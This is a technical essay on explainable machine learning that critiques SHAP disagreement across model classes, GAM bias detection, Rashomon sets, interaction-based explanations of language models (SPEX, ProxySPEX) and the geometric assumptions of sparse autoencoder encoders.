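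The difference comes from one term in the Fourier expansion. With the features coded as −1 and +1, the tree computes ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂, and the linear model computes the same sum without the last term. When the bits are fair and independent, a parity (a product of bits, such as x₁x₂) averages zero until we have revealed all of its bits, so the last bit revealed gets the credit for the whole term. Each bit is last equally often, so SHAP divides every parity equally among its bits, and each feature gets half of the tree's extra ±0.25.

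The 2017 paper proves that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The values sum to the difference between the prediction and the average (local accuracy), absent features get nothing (missingness), and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). These properties are useful, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) points out that an earlier method for trees lacks consistency. But the theorem applies only after the analyst has chosen the model and defined v, so it does not help in choosing between the tree and the linear model.

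### Five models on 24 datasets

Thackshanaramana used 24 datasets from 16 fields, including medicine, finance and criminal justice, to measure how often this choice matters in practice. The datasets had between 4 and 856 features. On each one he trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression (a linear model), all with default settings. Three of the ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) use *boosting*, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth was a random forest. He repeated the training with three random seeds and kept only the test cases on which all five models predicted the same label, which averaged 68.3% of all test cases.

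For each remaining case, he compared the SHAP values of every pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the features in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The mean correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5. That share was 12.3% on a banknote dataset with four features and 61.4% on a text dataset with 856.

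Rank correlation gives every position equal weight, so with 856 features it mostly reflects the order of features that hardly affect the prediction. Thackshanaramana therefore also compared the three most important features. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three differed, though only 8.0% of pairs had none in common.

The Adult dataset records whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Thackshanaramana took 200 people from it for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. For 99.5% of them, the models' top three features differed. XGBoost's were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex among the main reasons only in logistic regression. XGBoost may still discriminate by sex, since the "relationship" column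 includes the values "husband" and "wife".

### Whether the model class causes the gap

Thackshanaramana concludes that the model class determines the explanation, and regards a further experiment as his central evidence. On 20 datasets, he held the training data fixed and compared an XGBoost model with logistic regression and with a second XGBoost model trained from a different random seed. The two XGBoost models had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on every dataset, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. He infers that the whole gap comes from the model class and none of it from training variation.

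The XGBoost documentation suggests a simpler reason for the perfect score. The seed matters when the program samples rows or features at random for its trees, but by default it uses all of them for every tree. The default booster also drops no trees at random. With these settings the seed has no effect, so the experiment compared a model with a copy of itself. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* does mention slight differences between runs, but attributes them to rounding and parallel processing. The correlation of 1.000 was automatic, so it cannot show that trees in general agree with one another.

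The better comparison is the original one, 0.676 against 0.415, because it involves different tree-growing programs. It is good evidence that ordinary tree ensembles and ordinary linear models rank features differently. A check with six linear models supports it. They used different penalties and loss functions, yet correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 with one another and at only 0.39 to 0.47 with trees. But several things besides the class vary between the groups:

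- **Fitting procedure.** Random forests and boosted ensembles are both sums of trees, but they correlated at only about 0.6, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 between two boosted ensembles. This difference comes from a preference within the class.
- **Accuracy.** Logistic regression averaged 79.2% and the tree ensembles 81.8% to 82.7%, so part of the gap may arise because the linear model had learned less.
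- **SHAP software.** The study used TreeSHAP, an exact method, for the trees and KernelSHAP, which samples, for logistic regression.

The last of these is hard to rule out. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that SHAP values can differ substantially between runs for the same person and model. Thackshanaramana checked for this and found that KernelSHAP's variance was 0.007 between runs, compared with 0.145 between models. But repeated runs would not reveal a constant difference between the two tools. According to SHAP's documentation, TreeSHAP can make several different assumptions about how features depend on one another, and it explains a model's raw output by default. If KernelSHAP explained probabilities or treated dependent features differently, some of the gap would come from the software. Thackshanaramana also used LIME, which fits a small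 linear model around each case, on five of the datasets, and the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. He suggests that LIME's linearity hides some of the differences between model classes.

Neural networks fit the conclusion poorly. In a separate comparison of three classes, the mean correlations were:

| | Linear | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.827 | 0.525 | 0.509 |
| Tree | | 0.717 | 0.509 |
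| Neural network | | | 0.552 |

Explanations from two neural networks agree barely more than those from a neural network and a tree. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the randomness of neural network training and acknowledges it as a limitation. So once an analyst has chosen a neural network, changing the random seed may change the explanation almost as much as switching to another model class.

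Even a linear model's explanations can change with its hyperparameters. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2025) repeatedly trained logistic regressions and random forests and reports that the SHAP values for each model class formed distinct clusters. The logistic regressions were fitted without randomness, so they varied only because their hyperparameters did. The number of clusters is less reliable than the variation, because Bensmail subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales the remainder to a standard length before clustering. If changing the penalty moves the explanations gradually along a line, these steps place each explanation at one of two opposite points, and a smooth change looks like two separate explanations.

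### The same label from different functions

Thackshanaramana calls two models prediction-equivalent when they output the same label, but SHAP usually explains a score. In the loan example, the tree and the linear model approve the same people, yet an applicant with neither a job nor a clean record scores 0 in the tree and −0.25 in the linear model. The models are different functions whose scores fall on the same side of the threshold. SHAP depends only on inputs and outputs, so if the two scores were equal for every possible input and the analyst used the same definition of v, the SHAP values would be identical regardless of model class. The disagreement in the study therefore does not come from models computing the same function for different reasons.

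This is also a problem for a theorem in the study, which states that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. One step in the argument is that two trees with the same predictions must have the same SHAP values, since SHAP depends only on a model's outputs. That reasoning would apply equally to a tree and a linear model with the same predictions, but the next step is that their SHAP values must differ. The two steps are compatible only if "prediction" means a label in one and a score in the other.

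The gap remains even without interactions if a feature has a curved effect, contrary to what the theorem implies. Suppose a disease is most dangerous for the very young and the very old. A tree can represent this with two splits on age, but a linear model has to make the risk rise or fall steadily with age. The two models will give different reasons for the same diagnosis even if age is the only feature with a curved effect and nothing interacts with it.

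### Additive models and hidden bias

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) can represent curved effects but not interactions. It replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

An analyst can plot each curve in a GAM and see how the score changes with that feature. As in a linear model, revealing a feature changes the expected score by the same amount regardless of which other features are known, provided the hidden features vary independently of it. That amount is the curve's height at the person's value minus its average height. Interactions therefore cannot cause two GAMs to disagree.

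Generalized additive models (GAMs) can differ greatly in their explanations even when they are about equally accurate. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of fitting them on ten datasets. Four of the methods had nearly the same average accuracy, but their curves often differed. One dataset, COMPAS, was used to predict which of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. A GAM built from smooth curves, called splines, suggested strong racial bias in the data, while another, EBM-BF, showed almost no effect of race. The spline model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 74.3% of the time and EBM-BF did so 74.5% of the time, so accuracy gives no useful reason to prefer either.

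EBM-BF is a variant of the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds each feature's curve from small trees. The standard EBM cycles through the features, so each can help account for the remaining error. EBM-BF always picks the feature that reduces the error most, and once a strong feature has accounted for what a weaker, correlated one could contribute, the weaker one gets little or nothing. If postcode predicts race, for example, EBM-BF can put the effect of race into the curve for postcode. The curve for race is then flat even though the predictions still differ by race. The standard EBM showed much larger effects of race and sex than EBM-BF did. Chang and colleagues do not claim that these effects are causally correct, only that they alert people to a possible bias that EBM-BF would hide.

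They also found that using fewer features can make predictions worse for small groups. On COMPAS, EBM-BF's cross-entropy error was 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. But there were only 31 Asian defendants, and EBM-BF did better for the 11 Native American defendants. On the Adult data, which contain larger groups, the error was 5.3% higher overall and 19.1% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

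### The Rashomon set

The GAMs that disagree about race belong to a *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models whose error is within some tolerance ε of the best model's. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Whether a model belongs depends on ε. In Thackshanaramana's study, for instance, logistic regression is in the set only if the analyst accepts an average loss of about 3.5 percentage points compared with XGBoost.

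The variety of models in the set matters more for explanation than their number, and it differs greatly between datasets. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) found that on about a third of 23 datasets, the baseline's most important feature ranked outside the top three in almost every model that beat the baseline. On another third, they found no model that beat the baseline and ranked that feature outside its top three.

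Analysts sometimes try to choose among the models in the set by checking which one finds something known to be real. Chang and colleagues did this with intensive care records. One feature measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Doctors often had not measured it in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM's curve showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at 332, but the splines smoothed it away. The EBM also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

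A further experiment gives reason to doubt the second finding. The researchers kept the patients' features but replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a known GAM, so that they could compare every fitted curve with the truth. Each method tended to do best on data it had generated itself. When a smooth spline had generated the outcomes, the tree-based GAMs still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so dips in those places are weak evidence about doctors' behaviour. The drop at 332 is more convincing because the filled-in values explain it independently of any model.

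### True to the model or true to the data

The explanations of a person's predicted income under XGBoost and under logistic regression may each correctly describe their own model. They contradict each other only if the analyst reads them as statements about what determines income. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and connect it to the definition of v, which has to specify how the hidden features vary.

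*Interventional* SHAP draws the hidden features without regard to the known ones, while *observational* SHAP draws them from people who resemble this person on the known features. The two agree only when the features are independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

Suppose a model's output is simply x₁, and a second feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a person has the value 1 on each. Interventional SHAP gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. With observational SHAP, revealing x₂ first raises the expected value of x₁ to 0.8, and revealing it second changes nothing. x₂ therefore gets the average, 0.4, even though the model never uses it, and x₁ gets 0.6. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in US health survey data, where body mass index received credit for the predictions of a linear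 model that did not include it.

The rule that a linear model's attribution to one feature doesn't depend on the other features therefore holds for interventional SHAP, but not for observational SHAP when features are correlated. Thackshanaramana's proof starts from the observational definition and then substitutes the interventional averages, which requires the features to be independent.

Observational SHAP can reveal that a model relies on a stand-in for a feature that the analyst deliberately left out, such as race. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between observational and interventional SHAP depends on the question. An applicant refused by a bank needs to know about the bank's model, which calls for interventional SHAP. They trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and set the top features to their average values one at a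 time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen because, for a linear score, a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the score drops when that feature is set to its average.

Their other experiment used explanations to learn about the world rather than about a model. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. A lasso, a linear model whose penalty drives many weights to zero, tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. Ranking the genes by observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did, because it gave some credit to the discarded genes. An elastic net adds a ridge penalty to the lasso's, which spreads weight across correlated features, as in the six-row example. With interventional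 SHAP, it also recovered more of the 40 than the lasso did. Fitting it took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours. Either the attribution method or the model can therefore spread credit across correlated features, and a reader who sees only the final ranking cannot tell which did.

Neither version of SHAP measures how much a feature affects the outcome in the world, though researchers often assume it does. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% presented the results as facts about the data. To test this practice, they simulated loan decisions from a known linear rule and trained a neural network that predicted 86% of them correctly. For one approved applicant, a married man with no missed payments, SHAP gave the largest positive value to missed payments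 and a negative value to being married. In the simulated rule, missed payments reduce the chance of approval and marriage slightly increases it.

The positive value for missed payments is reasonable, because SHAP compares the applicant with the average, and having no missed payments is better than average. Anyone who concludes that missed payments help applicants has misread a correct attribution. The negative value for marriage, however, must come from an error in the network or in the SHAP estimate. The man is married and the true effect of marriage is positive, so an accurate attribution to the true rule would also be positive. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using such results to suggest hypotheses, then testing them separately.

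An auditor checking whether a bank's XGBoost model relies on sex can therefore ignore what logistic regression would have shown, since the bank does not use it. But for an economist studying whether sex affects income, the disagreement between the two models is a reason not to trust either ranking yet. Agreement between model classes would be at least some evidence that a pattern comes from the data.

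## Explaining language models by sparse interactions

SHAP values and linear weights give each feature one number, which works poorly for text because words often act together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which is praise only because "never" cancels "fails". A list of single-word scores cannot represent that interaction.

### From a text to a Boolean function

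To explain a language model's output on one text, an analyst can hide some of the words and see how the output changes. A bit for each word records whether the analyst kept it or replaced it with a placeholder token. For a text of n words, the model's output is then a function of n bits, defined over 2ⁿ masked versions of the text, and it has a Fourier expansion. The output has to be a single number, so researchers use the score for "positive" for a sentiment classifier, and a measure of how probable the original answer remains when words are hidden for a model that writes answers.

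Suppose we mask only "never" and "fails", and code a kept word as +1 and a masked word as −1. The scores below are invented, but Kang and colleagues describe the same change from positive to negative when "never" is removed.

| Text | "never" | "fails" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Her acting ___ fails to impress | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Her acting never ___ to impress | +1 | −1 | −1 |
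| Her acting ___ ___ to impress | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The coefficient on the pair is the average of the score times both bits, which is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "never" alone, and 0 for "fails" and for the constant:

score = 0.5 · never + 1.5 · never · fails

The squared coefficients are 0.25 and 2.25, so the pair accounts for 90% of the variance.

### Three restrictions on the explanation

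With 2ⁿ possible coefficients, each explainer has to choose which ones to look for.

The *LASSO* explainer is a sparse linear model with one weight per word, so in the example it would capture at most 10% of the variance however many masks the analyst tried. The analyst could give it a term for every group of up to five words, but a 100-word text has about 79 million such groups.

SPEX allows larger groups of words and relies on only a few groups mattering. It chooses masks in structured batches of 256, and transforming the outputs of one batch gives 256 totals. Each parity of the full text adds its coefficient, with a plus or minus sign, to exactly one total, so if few parities matter, many totals contain a single large coefficient. To find which words that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the batch after switching a chosen set of words between kept and masked. The total changes sign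 if the parity includes an odd number of the switched words. A series of switches produces a pattern of signs, which a decoding algorithm from telecommunications converts into a list of words. SPEX then subtracts the coefficient from the other totals that include it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its total, and repeats the process.

This procedure also favours small groups of words. Decoding is certain to work only if the words in the interaction and the wrong signs total at most five. Kang and colleagues chose that limit because the important interactions usually involved fewer than five words. They acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the function is not sparse. SPEX also needs about 20,000 queries for a text of 100 words.

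Butler and colleagues' method, ProxySPEX, reduces the number of queries by also relying on *hierarchy*, which means that an important interaction usually contains smaller interactions that are also important.

| Explainer | What it relies on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | Words act separately | Groups of words carry much of the variance |
| SPEX | Few parities matter, and most are small | Many parities matter a little |
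| ProxySPEX | Important groups contain important smaller groups | A group matters but none of its parts does |

### How ProxySPEX computes a coefficient

ProxySPEX first draws random masks that keep each word with probability ½ and queries the language model on each masked text. It then fits boosted trees that predict the model's output from the mask.

In the example, the tree splits on "never" first because the average score is 0.5 when "never" is present and −0.5 when it is absent, while the average is 0 whether or not "fails" is present. Inside either branch, "fails" changes the score by 3, so the tree splits on it next. The score is a small staircase function. If the coefficient on "never" were zero, only the interaction between the two words would remain, which is a bare XOR that greedy trees rarely find.

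The program then converts the tree into Fourier coefficients, working up from the leaves. Where "never" is present, the leaves are 2 and −1. Half their sum is the constant for that branch, 0.5, and half their difference is the coefficient on "fails", 1.5. Where "never" is absent, the leaves are −2 and 1, which give a constant of −0.5 and a coefficient of −1.5. At the root, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients on "fails" is 0, so "fails" has no effect alone. Half their difference, (1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.5, is the coefficient on the pair. The program does the same for every tree and adds the results.

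Finally, ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. It may also re-estimate them by regression on the original queries if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

### How much the interactions add

Butler and colleagues compared the explainers on four tasks:

| Task | Units masked | Units per input | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
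| HotpotQA, questions about several Wikipedia articles | sentences | 64–128 | Llama |
| DROP, questions that require counting or sorting facts in a passage | words | 256–512 | Llama |
| MS-COCO, images with captions | image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

*Faithfulness* here is the share of the variance in the model's output that an explainer predicted on 1,000 new random masks. On average, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, depending on the number of queries. LASSO stopped improving as queries increased because it has no terms for interactions. On the film reviews and captions, SPEX needed about ten times as many queries as ProxySPEX to reach the same faithfulness. The difference in time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP.

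About 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of the full set on these two tasks, even though a 300-word review has 2³⁰⁰ possible parities. This is strong evidence that the function is sparse. But 200 interactions are a lot for a person to read, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to interpret than single-word scores.

Some of the interactions also match judgements that people made independently. In HotpotQA, annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. For one input of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

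Whether interactions are worth the extra queries depends on the task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five attention heads most important for arithmetic problems in a Llama model. A method that treats each head separately did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500. The comparison put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, since it had a tenth of the budget that Butler and colleagues had used in similar experiments and searched only 96 of the 1,024 heads. The result suggests that scoring units separately can be enough to find the strongest components, even if they interact.

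### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the model

ProxySPEX's coefficients are exact for the fitted trees but only approximate for the language model, as Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method, ProxySHAP, corrects the coefficients by adding an estimate of the interactions in the trees' errors. This correction becomes very noisy for larger groups of units. They recommend it for inputs of fewer than 30 units, or when the number of queries greatly exceeds n^(k−1) for groups of k units. For groups of three in a 300-word review, n^(k−1) is 90,000, while Butler and colleagues used at most about 20,000 queries for such a review. For long texts, the trees' inductive bias therefore mostly remains in the explanation.

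Greedy trees find hierarchical interactions much more easily than others, so using trees as the only evidence for hierarchy would have been circular. Butler and colleagues avoided this by measuring hierarchy with SPEX. They ran SPEX on 20 examples per task from the film reviews and captions until it explained more than 90% of the variance. They then listed the interactions with the k largest coefficients, removed one word at a time from each, and calculated what share of the resulting smaller groups were also on the list. The average share was above 80% for every k they tried.

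SPEX has no built-in preference for hierarchy, because it decodes each interaction from that interaction's own signs. The share could therefore have been low, so the result is evidence about the models. However, single-word terms can inflate the share. Removing the word from such a term leaves the constant, so single words count as fully supported whenever the constant is on the list. A purely additive function would score 100%. A list with the constant, 79 single words and 20 pairs would score 80% even if none of the words in the pairs were also listed alone.

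A second measure, the *staircase rate*, rules out that extreme case. It is the share of listed interactions that one can build up a word at a time without leaving the list, and it was nearly 100%. The 20 unsupported pairs would have reduced it to 80%. But some support can arise by chance. If a captioned image has 70 units and all 70 appear alone among the top 200 terms, every pair on the list automatically has support. Butler and colleagues do not report how much support to expect by chance, which they could estimate by shuffling the words among the larger interactions and recomputing the rates.

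The 90% threshold also limits the finding. An input whose function was not sparse would probably never reach it, so the result applies only to inputs that suit SPEX. Even for those inputs, up to 10% of the variance is unexplained, and that remainder would probably include any unsupported interactions among six or more words.

The trees' success provides some further support. On planted functions, Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did well when every subset of an important group also had a coefficient, and poorly when the function consisted of ten random groups of five with no smaller terms. If the language models' main interactions had been like the second kind, the trees should have predicted new masks badly, but they matched SPEX with a tenth of the queries.

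These planted functions would also be a good test of the hierarchy measurement. If SPEX works as intended, the top ten terms of the function with no smaller groups should score close to zero, and those of the fully hierarchical function should score close to 100%. Butler and colleagues used the functions only to compare proxies, so this test remains to be done.

Another useful comparison would be a language model with random weights. A high rate there would mean that the hierarchy comes from the architecture or the masking rather than from anything the model learned about language. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest published experiment, which tracked interactions during the training of image classifiers, BERT models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. Medium-sized interactions dominated before training.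 Early training removed these and left small ones, and larger ones appeared later.

This shows that the extraction method does not produce small interactions from every network. But the medium-sized interactions in untrained networks may mean little. Random outputs would give a similar pattern because there are more medium-sized groups of inputs than small ones. Ten inputs, for example, have 252 groups of five and only ten groups of one. The experiment also doesn't settle the question about hierarchy, because it measured the size of interactions and not whether large ones contain smaller ones.

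The evidence favours a real hierarchy in how these models respond to masked inputs, at least for the large interactions that SPEX can detect. We don't yet know how much stronger this hierarchy is than chance would produce, or whether training creates it.

### What masking does to the text

Random masks keep about half the words. For a 300-word review, almost every mask keeps between 124 and 176 words, so the analyst never sees the model's response to anything close to the original. Faithfulness therefore measures how well an explainer predicts the model's responses to texts with about half their words missing, which nobody would normally give it.

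This reduces the apparent importance of phrases. A five-word phrase survives intact in only one mask in 32. If the intact phrase adds 1 to the score, it contributes about 0.03 to the variance, while a single word that adds 1 contributes 0.25. Both add the same amount to the score of the full review, but the phrase has about an eighth of the effect on faithfulness. An explainer could miss the phrase that decides a review and still look very accurate.

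Butler and colleagues also tested the explainers on inputs closer to the original text. They used each explainer to choose a few units to remove from the full input, then measured how much the model's output changed. Removing the units chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen with LASSO. This suggests that the interactions ProxySPEX finds are also useful near the original input, although the test did not check them individually.

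The choice of placeholder also matters, because different placeholders define different functions and so can produce different interactions for the same text. A model that rarely saw the placeholder in training may react to the unfamiliar token as well as to the missing words. This choice is easy to overlook in Butler and colleagues' paper, where the main text describes a mask token but the appendix describes an unknown-word token for the reviews and both question-answering tasks.

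*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) addresses this problem by learning what value a hidden input should take. It uses the sparsity of interactions to define the best value, as Ren, Gao and colleagues explain in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (2023). This is a reasonable way to get concise explanations, but an analyst who chooses the mask to make interactions sparse can't then treat that sparsity as an independent finding about the network.

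### Counting ANDs instead of parities

Many researchers describe interactions as ANDs, using the Möbius basis instead of parities. They call each coefficient a *Harsanyi dividend*, the effect of a group of words minus the effects already assigned to its smaller parts. For the pair in the example, the dividend is 2 − (−1) − (−2) + 1 = 6.

| Basis | Constant | "never" | "fails" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
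| Parity | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| AND | 1 | −2 | −3 | 6 |

Both rows reproduce all four scores, but "never" is negative in one because adding it lowers the score when "fails" is hidden, and positive in the other because adding it raises the score on average.

Ren, Gao and colleagues measured AND interactions in three language models, masking ten words per sentence. Of the 1,024 possible interactions, an average of about 30 exceeded 5% of the largest in two of the models, and about 50 did in the third. They also proved that this number is limited if interactions involving more than a certain number of words are zero and average confidence rises, but not too steeply, as more words become visible. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the condition that confidence rises. The rest had more interactions on average, but still fewer than 100.

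The researchers acknowledge that the proof depends as much on the task as on the network. It does not cover a network that computes the parity of its inputs, because parity needs a very large number of ANDs, but they consider such tasks untypical of classification. An OR raises a similar problem, because "at least one of these ten words is present" expands into 1,023 ANDs.

Later work therefore allows both ANDs and ORs. It splits the model's output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) found that its version of this approach gave sparser interactions than the original AND definition on the same networks. This is unsurprising, since the class is richer and the procedure is designed to find sparse interactions, but it means that the number of interactions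 attributed to a network depends on the extraction method.

The sparsest description may not be unique either. Suppose two words each add 1 to the score. One can describe this with a separate term for each word, or with an AND and an OR of the two words, where every term has a coefficient of 1. Both descriptions give the same score for every mask, and their absolute coefficients have the same sum. But the second description contains two interactions between words that act independently in the first.

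*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites a theorem that the extracted AND and OR interactions predict a language model's output on every masked input. When all the interactions are included, this is true of any function, so it reveals nothing specific to language models. The informative result is that a few interactions can closely approximate the outputs. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the largest 3% to 5% of interactions matched the outputs with little error.

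ANDs are easier to interpret than parities but harder to estimate. An AND coefficient for k words combines 2^k outputs, so if the noise in those outputs is independent, the coefficient has 2^k times the variance of a single output. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier search for sparse ANDs failed in practice for this reason. They recommend finding the parities first and converting them. But the conversion multiplies parity coefficients by 2^k, so an error of 0.01 in one of them becomes 0.32 in a five-word AND.

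The hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on also depends on the basis. Suppose a model's score rises by 1 only when three particular words are all present. In the AND basis this is a single interaction with no smaller ones beneath it, so the function is not hierarchical. In the parity basis the same function has eight coefficients of ⅛, one for each subset of the three words, so it is hierarchical. A language model that responded to a few combinations of words would therefore show the pattern that Butler and colleagues found, even if it had not built those combinations from simpler ones.

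The same relationship limits one of Thies and colleagues' tests. They worried that tree proxies might do well only because many of the models they explained were trees, so they also tried other targets, including functions with randomly planted AND coefficients. ProxySHAP kept its advantage. But planted ANDs are hierarchical in the parity basis, which makes them easy for trees to find, so this test could not show how ProxySHAP handles a bare parity.

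## Sparse autoencoders: the encoder decides which concepts can appear

Unlike a probe, which can find only the properties an analyst names in advance, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a network's activations and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then read the texts on which each direction appears and give it a name, such as "legal citations". The SAE's design still restricts what it can find.

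### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. The directions overlap, but they interfere little if only a few features are active at a time. An activation vector x is then a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a positive number.

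An SAE tries to recover both the directions and the amounts. Its *encoder* gives each unit a score, which is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, and then sets most of the scores to zero. The scores that remain are the amounts, z. Each unit also has a direction, d, and the *decoder* adds up the directions in those amounts:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of:

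‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises large amounts, which pushes most of them to zero.

The main variants differ in how the encoder removes scores. A *ReLU* encoder removes the negative ones. *JumpReLU* gives each unit its own learned threshold and removes every score below it. *TopK* keeps only the k highest scores for each input, so it needs no penalty, and then removes any of these that are negative. *BatchTopK* limits a whole batch to an average of k scores per input, so one input can use more than k units if another uses fewer.

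### The region where a unit can fire

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes these rules as projections. A projection replaces a list of scores with the nearest list in a permitted set. ReLU permits every list without negative entries, so the scores (3, 1, −2) become (3, 1, 0). TopK also allows at most k positive entries, so with k = 1 the same scores become (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a second one that switches each unit on or off.

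The permitted set determines the shape of a unit's *receptive field*, the region of activation space where the unit fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit fires wherever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK unit's field also depends on the other units' scores. If the encoder has no constant terms, doubling the activation x doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so the field consists of pyramids with their tips at the origin. A unit can fire on one concept and nothing else only if a region of the permitted shape can contain that concept and exclude the others. Using ReLU or JumpReLU therefore assumes that a plane can separate each concept from the others. Using TopK assumes that concepts lie at different angles and, because k is fixed, that they all need about the same number of units.

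Hindupur and colleagues tested the first assumption with six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The centre of the inner cluster at (1, 0) is a weighted average of the three outer centres, with weights 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. A ReLU unit's score there is therefore the same weighted average of its scores at the outer centres, and it can be positive only if at least one of those scores is positive. So any ReLU unit that fires on this inner cluster also fires on an outer one.

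They scored units by F1, which combines the share of a concept's examples that a unit fires on with the share of its firings that are correct. For the inner concept, the best possible score with a flat boundary is 0.67, which a unit gets by firing on the inner cluster and one outer cluster. The trained ReLU and JumpReLU units scored no more than 0.5, the score for firing on the inner cluster and two outer ones. So no unit in this class can capture the inner concept perfectly, and training did not find the best one available. Both encoders scored a perfect 1 on an outer cluster.

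TopK fails on a different arrangement. If one cluster is at (1, 0) and another is at (3, 0), a TopK encoder with k = 1 and no constants activates the same unit for both, whereas a ReLU unit with the score x₁ − 2 fires only on the second. Real TopK encoders have constants, which loosen this restriction. The fixed k is also a problem when one concept varies along a line and another varies in every direction in the plane, because k = 1 is enough for the first but gives the second one number when it needs two.

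In a larger experiment, Hindupur and colleagues built five concepts with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k exceeded the concept's number of dimensions, while the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders reached 80% for nearly all the concepts at most settings. But TopK also did rather poorly on the six clusters, even though they all lie at different angles, which should suit it. The researchers suggest that TopK's units varied in quality, since the best one captured an outer cluster well.

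Raising k can improve reconstruction but make rarely firing units less consistent across paraphrases. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether units that fired on a text still fired on a paraphrase of it. Among units that fire rarely, the share that still fired fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. Many of these units score just above the cutoff, so a small change in their competitors' scores can push them below it. An analyst might then conclude that a concept is absent from the paraphrase when its score has barely changed.

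### An encoder built for clusters

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, for concepts that no plane can separate and that need different numbers of units. Each unit has a *prototype*, a point in activation space, and the unit's score is −λ times the squared distance from x to that point. SpaDE then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1.

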